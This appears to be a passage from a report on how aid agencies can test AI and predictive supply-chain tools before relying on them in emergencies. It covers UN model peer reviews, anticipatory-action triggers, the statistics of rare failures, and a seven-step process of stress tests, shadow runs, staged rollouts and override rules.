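- In a **jump process**, demand follows a similar random walk, but about one step in ten brings an extra jump. The jumps average about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 20%.

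None of these resembles a flood that raises demand ninefold in a week. Even in a step with a jump, a ninefold rise would be more than nine standard deviations above the average, so it would practically never happen. In the main tests, Jin capped the demand figure given to the program at 2,000 kits. Under the Poisson process, every site would reach that cap within about 27 steps, and the figure would then stop changing. Jin also tried a cap of 3,000, but that is only 2.5 times the lowest starting demand.

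In these tests, Jin's program met a larger share of demand than three other methods. The results are evidence that the program does well when demand changes fairly gradually, deliveries arrive without delay, and warehouses can buy more kits whenever they run out. Jin concludes that the design can deal with many situations in an emergency, which is a broader claim than the tests support.

Simulations can still be useful. If a method fails in a simple simulated world, an agency has little reason to trust it in a harder real one. Simulations can also show where software doesn't help. When Jin left the network with too few collection centres, training didn't improve the program's average reward, because there weren't enough kits to send.

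Researchers can also simulate a problem whose best answer they know. Alvo and colleagues tested their network on four types of stock problem for which earlier researchers had worked out the lowest possible cost, or a limit it can't fall below. On average, the network's costs were within 0.35% of that figure. Researchers can't run this check on real sales data, because nobody knows what the ideal orders would have been. A simulation can also count all unmet demand, which a clinic's records leave out.

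*Federated Learning-Driven Digital Twin* (Cherif, 2025) proposes a system in which relief sites train a shared model without pooling their sensitive records, and a live simulation helps staff choose a plan. Cherif tried the idea on a fictional case based on the 2022 floods in Pakistan and describes it as still a concept. Such an exercise can show how the parts would fit together and reveal a missing step, but it can't show that aid would arrive sooner, because Cherif chose the facts of the case.

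### How the UN reviews predictive models

OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, runs the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which reviews predictive models for aid organisations. The centre published a draft of its method as *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019). Under the draft, centre staff would first check whether a model was ready for review, including whether its code and data were available. Three unpaid experts would then examine the model. The centre would send their findings privately to the organisation that submitted the model, which could decide whether to publish them.

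| Reviewer | Typical questions | What the answers show about a new emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Where do the data come from? How did the developers handle missing data and test the model? | How accurate the model was in past emergencies, if the test data include any |
| Humanitarian relevance | How long does it take to get from forecast to action? Is there local capacity to act? | Whether staff could use a correct forecast |
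| Ethical | Whom would a false alarm or a missed crisis harm? Does the model protect people's privacy? | How much harm a failure would do, but not how likely it is |

The centre decided that this version focused too much on technical documentation and risked neglecting issues that matter for decisions, according to *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics*. The revised process has five steps:

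1. The developers describe the model on a standard form called a model card.
2. An expert carries out a technical review.
3. The organisation submits a plan for using the model.
4. Another expert reviews the ethics of that use.
5. The centre issues a final report.

The ethical review alone offers a list of 17 possible issues, as Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, explains.

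These reviews can identify weaknesses that matter in an emergency. The centre's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes a technical review in which the UN refugee agency's innovation team found that Foresight cannot capture sudden displacement because of limits in its data. An agency that knows this can avoid relying on the model in those cases. The centre postponed the ethical review because nobody had yet defined what actions the forecasts would lead to.

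### A typhoon during the review

A typhoon model from 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, is the clearest example of what a review can catch. The model predicts what share of houses a typhoon will destroy in each municipality of the Philippines. Under a plan adopted in September 2021, a UN emergency fund would release up to $7.5 million if the model predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes in two regions. That December, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes across the country. The centre's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines* explains that the storm strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before landfall. Weather forecasts had not predicted this, so the model never triggered the plan.

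The review ran from September 2021 to July 2022, so the plan was in force before the reviewers had finished. Their findings appear in the centre's *Model Report* (2022). The technical reviewer asked the developers to state how well the model performs on different typhoons and how large an error they would accept. The ethical reviewer noted that the model had predicted an extreme event only a few hours before Typhoon Goni made landfall in 2020, and that in 2019 it had reached its trigger only 12 hours before Typhoon Phanfone landed, too late to plan any aid. The ethical form has a column for missed crises, which may be why the ethical reviewer was the one to raise these failures.

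The reviewer who completed the centre's technical form, the *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2021), did not check the code in detail, although the 2019 draft had asked technical reviewers to reproduce the results where applicable. The developers said the outliers in their results came mainly from Typhoon Haiyan, which caused an unprecedented surge that the model did not yet capture. The ethical reviewer also found that the model predicts poorly when damage is very high, which is when an agency most needs it.

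After Rai, the centre recommended planning for storms that strengthen suddenly, and 510 began work on adding other sources of typhoon forecasts. Both steps should help the response to future storms.

Sometimes there is little past data to review. The centre's *Model Report* on a drought trigger in Burkina Faso (2022) notes that the backtest was limited and recommends more accuracy checks. Most of its ethical findings concern other matters, such as why the plan left out a high-risk region, whether it took money from more urgent needs, and whether a person could stop the trigger.

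### Limits of these reviews

Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) describes practical problems with the centre's process. Reviewers volunteer in their spare time and may not know whether they should run the code. They see mainly what the developers submit, and developers may leave out information that reflects badly on them. Developers also don't have to make the changes reviewers recommend. These findings come from workshops and surveys with a handful of participants, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

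The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Science* page still invites organisations to submit models for review and experts to apply as reviewers. In September 2024 the centre published a review of a system that forecasts conflict. Its reviews from 2023 cover drought and flood triggers, displacement and a risk index. None of these is a supply chain tool like SCOUT or Optimus. An agency with an accurate forecast of damaged houses must still work out how many tarpaulins to send and whether trucks can get through.

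CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* covers humanitarian AI more broadly, including products that agencies buy. It advises agencies to secure the right to audit a product and to be told when the vendor changes the model. It also advises them to compare a system's performance with documented baselines before and during use. If those baselines come from ordinary months, a tool could pass every check and agencies still wouldn't know how it performs in a flood. The framework gives affected communities a role at every stage because they may notice problems that internal testing misses. In a new kind of emergency, though, they could report many of those problems only after the tool had started to fail.

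## What tests would justify relying on a tool in an emergency?

Aid agencies have not agreed on what tests a supply chain tool must pass. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the humanitarian sector had no common standard for judging whether a predictive model was rigorous and ready for use, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice*. An agency could test a tool in seven steps, starting with desk work and ending with use in a real response, so that a tool that fails an early step never puts anyone at risk. In the table, "inferred" marks a practice that follows from the evidence on how tools fail but is not yet usually required.

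| Step | Current practice |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision, users, emergencies and baseline | Agencies write down triggers and plans, but seldom planners' own forecasts |
| 2. Hold out whole disasters and regions | Replaying the past in order is established; holding out whole disasters is inferred |
| 3. Score each phase separately | Counting hits and false alarms is established; scoring shortages by phase is inferred |
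| 4. Stress-test the tool | Inferred |
| 5. Run it live without acting on it | Inferred |
| 6. Introduce it in stages with a comparison group | Established in research, rare in emergencies |
| 7. Set and rehearse rules for overriding and stopping | Drills and staged triggers are established; rules for stopping are largely inferred |

### False alarms and missed events

The closest existing practice is anticipatory action, in which agencies release aid when a forecast crosses a threshold agreed in advance. The plan that never triggered before Typhoon Rai was one such scheme. Agencies activated these schemes 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million, according to PreventionWeb. The threshold is usually set for a hazard such as wind speed, not for the number of kits people will need. But as with a supply tool, staff have to act before they can know whether the forecast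 is right.

Suppose a district has a drought in 4 years out of 20, and a trigger fires in 3 of those years and in 3 others. It catches 75% of the droughts, and half of its activations are false alarms. It is right in 16 of the 20 years, or 80%, but a trigger that never fires would be right just as often, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023) reports that the trigger's developers also counted hits, misses and false alarms. In Somalia, developers chose the drought thresholds that best balanced hits and false alarms, according to GIScience's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia*.

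A false alarm doesn't necessarily mean that a scheme is faulty. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) point out in *Managing basis risks effectively* that anyone who acts on an imperfect forecast will sometimes act in vain. If acting costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of damage, it pays on average whenever the chance of the event is above 25%, by the same reasoning as the newsvendor rule. At exactly 25%, three out of four activations would be false alarms and the scheme would still break even.

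Estimates of real error rates are based on very few events. In 2022 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) introduced a simplified type of plan, and by June 2025 national societies had activated five of them. The hazard arrived in three cases, according to IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), and in two of those the societies acted much later than planned. Two false alarms in five activations are consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

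A list of activations also leaves out events where a plan should have triggered but didn't. In 2016, for example, an insurance scheme called African Risk Capacity failed to trigger for a drought in Malawi. Thompson and Gibbins link the failure partly to unsuitable data on what farmers had planted.

### Step 1: State the decision and the baseline

An agency first needs to write down a decision that the tool might improve, such as how many water kits a logistics team should send to each district in the first 12 weeks after a flood. It also needs to say how bad a missing kit is compared with a leftover one, and what result would count as failure. It should do this before the test, because once the results are in, it can usually find some measure on which the tool did well. Bishi and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their predictions before they tested pretrained models on traffic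 data.

How far ahead a tool has to forecast depends on the decision it informs. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) suggest in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* that if staff must request supplies six weeks in advance, the model should forecast about two months ahead.

The definition of the emergency can determine whether a tool passes. For a trigger in Malawi, partners defined a dry spell as at least 14 consecutive days with no more than 2 mm of rain in total. This matched what affected communities had experienced, but Poirier (2021) explains in *Detecting Dry Spells in Malawi* that the available weather data could not measure or predict such small amounts accurately. An agency can switch to a definition that is easier to forecast, but it then has to check that the new definition still identifies the events that harm people.

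The baseline should include a simple average, the agency's own plans after correction, and the judgement of experienced planners. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz say the true benchmark is what field teams would have predicted without the tool, but they note that many organisations don't document how they make decisions. An agency can start to fix this before buying any software by asking planners to record their forecasts and orders. Completing this step only establishes what would count as failure in the later tests.

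### Step 2: Hold out whole disasters and regions

Developers often test a model on randomly chosen rows of data that they leave out of training. Suppose a flood affected 40 clinics for 10 weeks, producing 400 weekly records. If the tester sets aside a random 80, the model trains on the other 320 and learns how much this flood raised demand. Estimating the 80 missing records is then much easier than forecasting demand during a flood that wasn't in the training data.

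In a fair test, the tester trains the tool only on data from before the flood, then backtests it week by week using only the records that had reached head office by each date. The tester then repeats the procedure for the next disaster. An agency that plans to use the tool in a new country should also test it on countries left entirely out of the training data. It should do this even if the new country's data look similar, because a small measured shift can still hurt accuracy, as it did with weekend traffic in San Diego. For a pretrained model, the safest test is a disaster that happened after its training data end.

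The rule about dates applies to every input. If the tool uses flood warnings, the test needs the warning forecasters issued that morning, not a map of where the water eventually went. *Anticipatory action* (2022), an article by OCHA staff, calls archives of past forecasts critical for estimating how often a trigger will be right or wrong. When OCHA found no validated flood forecasts for South Sudan, it decided against a formal trigger but still used data to direct aid to high-risk areas before the rainy season.

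A tool that passes can apply what it learned from some disasters to others in the record, but it may still fail in a disaster unlike any of them. The Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* warns that today's risks "have moved well beyond what history can tell us". The record is also incomplete. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz note that data may be missing for exactly the regions with the most displacement, because staff can't get there to count people.

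### Step 3: Score onset, peak and recovery separately

Tests should score predictions of a crisis's onset separately, because onset is usually the hardest part to forecast. In a review of conflict prediction for OCHA, Caldwell (2022) discusses how hard it is to predict when a conflict will start, as well as the predictive power of past conflict. A model that predicts fighting will continue wherever it is already happening could score well overall and still miss every new war. Thompson and Gibbins add that root-mean-square error, a common measure, favors smooth forecasts, which are less likely to capture extremes.

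An agency should also score decisions instead of forecasts. The invented results below compare planners with a tool in one flood.

| | Planners | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Households without a kit, weeks 1–2 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Households without a kit, weeks 3–6 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Households without a kit, weeks 7–12 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total without a kit | 7,000 | 6,500 |
| Kits left over | 2,500 | 500 |

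The tool has the better total and wastes less, but it leaves 3,000 more households without clean water in the first two weeks, when they may have no other source. The agency could leave those two weeks to its planners and use the tool from week 3, an option it would not see from the total alone.

Tests should also measure how many days late the kits arrived and which households went short. Utkar (2026) reports in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that some areas with weak data looked less at risk than they were, and that these were sometimes the most vulnerable. An agency should therefore score districts with poor records separately, because a good overall average could hide poor results there.

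These scores depend on an estimate of need, which distribution records can't provide. Agencies usually survey households after a disaster. Huynh and Kiang (2023), in *AI for Anticipatory Action*, warn that the results of such surveys can vary drastically, partly because surveyors can't reach every household, and that nobody may know how many people have moved away. If the survey's margin of error is 2,000 households, a difference of 500 between the planners and the tool is too small to show which did better.

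### Step 4: Stress-test the tool

Testers can next take a disaster from the record and make it worse:

- Close the main road and see whether the tool still sends trucks along it.
- Cut off the stock reports for three days and check whether the tool flags the gap or fills it with zeros.
- Double the delivery time and check that the stock target rises to match.
- Raise demand to three and then ten times the highest level on record. A tool built on boosted trees may not respond at all.

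A flood can cause all four problems at once, so the testers should try every combination, which gives 16 versions of each disaster. A tool that can't forecast accurately in some versions still passes if it detects that conditions are unlike the data it was trained on, warns the planner and doesn't issue an order with high confidence.

Equipment can fail in extreme conditions even if the software is sound. One of Thompson and Gibbins's interviewees said that automatic weather stations designed in another part of the world glitched in heavy rain that was routine where they were installed. Stress tests can reveal such weaknesses, but only those somebody thinks to test for. They also don't measure how likely each combination is, so passing 15 of the 16 doesn't mean a tool will work 94% of the time.

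### How many disasters are enough?

Even a perfect record on past disasters is weak evidence if there are few of them. If a tool fails in a share p of disasters, its chance of getting through n independent disasters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
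|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

An agency that responds to three comparable floods a year would need almost 20 years to reach 59, and the developers would probably have replaced the model by then. A single failure raises the number required to 93.

The disasters must also be independent. Suppose a tool succeeds in ten districts in each of six floods, for a total of 60 successes. Districts in the same flood share weather, roads and suppliers. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the usual correction reduces the 60 successes to the equivalent of about 11 independent ones.

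When the UK Government Actuary's Department reviewed the dry-spell trigger in Malawi, the 20 years of data contained only a few dry spells. Meusz (2022), in *Malawi Dry Spells Anticipatory Action Trigger*, reports that the forecast caught two out of four with two months' warning. The true share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. OCHA had tied only $1.4 million of the $7 million available to the forecast, and would release the rest once satellite data showed that a dry spell had happened. Meusz judged this split appropriate, given the error rate. An agency with a new supply tool could similarly let it allocate a fifth of the stock.

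Pooling different hazards gives a larger sample. If a tool has succeeded in 50 floods and 9 earthquakes, the combined record puts its failure rate below 5%. But that assumes the tool is equally reliable in floods and earthquakes, and the nine earthquakes alone allow a failure rate of up to 28%. Statisticians can compromise by estimating a separate rate for each hazard and pulling it towards the average. They still have to assume that the hazards are alike in relevant ways, and nine earthquakes are too few to confirm that.

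Pooling data across places needs similar care. Huynh and Kiang give the example of using the effect of wildfire smoke on hospital admissions in one city to predict admissions in another. If the second city has an older population, researchers need to know the effect at each age. For water kits, they might need to know how many households in each place rely on wells.

An agency can simulate thousands of disasters, but more runs only make the estimate of a tool's failure rate more precise for the simulated world. Suppose the agency has seen the tool succeed in 10 real emergencies and decides to count its simulations as 20 more successes. The highest plausible failure rate would fall from 26% to about 10%. But the agency would have chosen the number 20 itself, and if trucks always arrive in its simulations, the right number might be zero.

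If a tool did better than the planners in five disasters out of five, that would be fairly good evidence that it usually does better. The chance of that result would be only 1 in 32 if the two were equally good. However, one very bad failure could outweigh many small improvements.

### Step 5: Run the tool live without acting on it

During a real emergency response, an agency can run the tool on live data and save its recommended orders without showing them to the planners, who work as usual. Software engineers call this a shadow run. Afterwards, the agency compares the tool's recommendations and the planners' decisions with what happened.

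A shadow run tests whether data arrive on time, whether the software works over a poor connection and whether the recommendations are ready before the trucks leave. These conditions are hard to recreate later. The planners' own decisions, made on the same day in the same crisis, provide the missing baseline. The test doesn't reduce anyone's aid, because the planners don't act on the tool's recommendations.

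But a shadow run can't show what would have happened if staff had followed the tool. Suppose the tool recommends sending 500 kits to a valley, but planners send 200 and people take them all. The records won't show whether anyone would have used the other 300, so the agency has to send someone to ask. A shadow run also can't show whether planners would trust the tool or ignore it.

The closest published example is wildfire detection in Australia. Utkar reports that responders gained confidence in an AI system by comparing its output with what they saw on the ground over several fire seasons, and that they had to check false alarms in the field before acting. Utkar writes for Omdena, an AI company involved in such projects. The article gives no error rates, so it shows how long such a comparison may take but not how well the system worked.

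Before the run begins, the agency needs to decide what to do if the tool predicts a deadly shortage that the planners haven't noticed. Keeping the prediction secret to protect the test would be wrong. The agency can appoint someone outside the planning team to read the output, check any such prediction and then pass it on to the planners. The agency then drops that district from the comparison but records the prediction and whether it was right.

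### Step 6: Introduce the tool in stages

If the tool does well in the shadow run, the agency can introduce it in a few districts at a time, in random order. Districts still waiting for it serve as the comparison group. The Sierra Leone trial showed that a government can do this in routine supply.

Such a trial is easier to justify than one that withholds food or medicine, because every district gets aid and only the planning method differs. The agency should also be unsure which method is better and unable to train every team at once. If the shadow run has already shown that one method leaves far more people without water, the agency shouldn't keep using that method just to have a comparison.

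When kits are scarce, the tool can get more for its own districts by taking them from the comparison group. The trial will then appear to show a benefit even though the total number of people with water has not risen. The agency can prevent this by fixing each group's supply in advance, or detect it by counting shortages in both groups. Someone independent should review the counts during the response and be able to end the trial early.

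Evaluators can use comparison groups even around a sudden disaster. *Anticipatory action* describes an evaluation of cash given to households in Bangladesh before extreme flooding. Three months later, these households had higher food consumption, wellbeing and earning potential than households that had received none, and those paid earlier benefited most. The evaluation tested early cash rather than a supply tool. The article also calls the humanitarian sector "traditionally relatively devoid of rigorous impact evaluations".

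A pilot can also harm people outside it by using money that could have helped them. UN OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) reports that the trigger's ethical reviewer found no analysis of its risks, harms and benefits, and asked OCHA to consider what the $15 million could achieve elsewhere. A supply tool costs far less than that, but the stock it directs may cost a similar amount.

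A successful trial during a flood shows that the tool improved supply in the participating districts in that emergency. It is evidence from only one disaster, even if many districts took part.

### Step 7: Decide in advance when to override or stop

Staff need to know who may overrule the tool, what would make them switch it off and what they would use instead. For the water kits, the rules might be:

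- A district logistics officer can change any order, but must record the reason and the tool's original figure.
- If stock reports are more than 48 hours old, the team stops using the tool for that district.
- If actual use falls outside the tool's 90% range three times in a row, the team stops using the tool everywhere. With sound forecasts and independent errors, this would happen by chance in only one set of three reports out of 1,000.
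- While the tool is off, the team sends one kit per affected household, based on the latest headcount.

Storm Chalane, which approached Mozambique in December 2020, shows why overrides are hard to judge. The Mozambique Red Cross had agreed to act if forecasters expected winds of 120 km/h at landfall. Three days before landfall, the forecast was 117 km/h. But the national weather service warned that the storm might strengthen quickly, and the region was still recovering from Cyclone Idai. The Red Cross and its partners acted anyway and reached 1,500 households with shelter and water supplies. The storm did less damage than forecast, according to the Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’*.

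This was close to a false alarm by the usual count. But Cyclone Eloise threatened the same districts a few weeks later, and the households used what they had received and learned to reinforce their homes and treat their water. The two aid workers who wrote the account conclude that acting was worth it, though their organisations took part in the decision. One case can't show whether overrides help in general. An agency can find out only if it records every override and the tool's recommendation.

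The Red Cross had rehearsed a full activation just weeks before Chalane but still struggled to load trucks and move goods 450 kilometres within the 72 hours available. A drill can show that staff know the rules and can switch methods quickly. To test whether they will notice when a tool produces plausible but wrong results, the organisers need to secretly feed it bad data during the exercise.

Existing schemes often leave such rules vague. The IFRC review recommends clarifying who may activate a plan when the forecast hasn't met the formal trigger. In Ethiopia, a drought trigger worked well but released aid in unplanned phases, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021). Two of the practitioners Thompson and Gibbins consulted wanted a way to cancel an activation when the forecast changed. Thompson and Gibbins caution that cancellation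 rules need careful design, or a scheme could keep switching on and off. A supply team could avoid this by requiring several good forecasts in a row before it turns the tool back on.

### The cost of waiting

Testing a tool in this sequence doesn't delay aid, because the first four steps take place between disasters and aid goes out as usual during a shadow run. But if the tool is better than current methods, people may suffer while the agency tests it, and an agency that insisted on 59 successes would never adopt anything.

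Meusz's review of the Malawi trigger found little evidence that dry spells, as the scheme defined them, coincided with need. It still advised weighing this weakness against the benefits of a simple, objective rule, the lack of alternatives and what could be learned from the pilot.

The evidence an agency requires should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A tool that has passed the first four steps could reasonably suggest which warehouse to check first, because a wrong suggestion wastes only an hour. It should also pass the live steps before an agency lets it act without a planner's approval on decisions that could leave a district out of stock. In a new crisis with no experienced planners, an agency might sensibly use a partly tested tool, as long as a person approves each order.

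The type of aid also affects how much harm an error does. The review of Niger's drought trigger describes a false alarm as more tolerable than a missed drought, because the scheme funds activities that help people even if the rains are good. The same holds for water kits that can be stored until the next flood, but not for vaccines that will expire or trucks that another district needs today.

### Testing the planners too

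Another objection is that agencies have rarely tested their present methods either. *A systematic literature review on the use of big data analytics* (Kondraganti, Narayanamurthy and Sharifi, 2022) cites an estimate from earlier publications that 35% to 40% of spending on relief logistics is wasted because of poor analysis and duplicated effort. The estimate doesn't show how much of that waste a better tool could prevent. But it would be unfair to reject a tool that fails in one flood out of five if planners fail in two out of five by the same standard.

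Steps 3, 5 and 6 address this by scoring the planners as well. If the planners do worse than an imperfect tool, the agency should use the tool, but it should still look at how each of them fails. Different planners are likely to make different mistakes, and a planner can respond to a phone call about a collapsed bridge. A faulty tool may make the same mistake in every district at once, so an agency that switches to it everywhere needs to keep some people who can plan without it.
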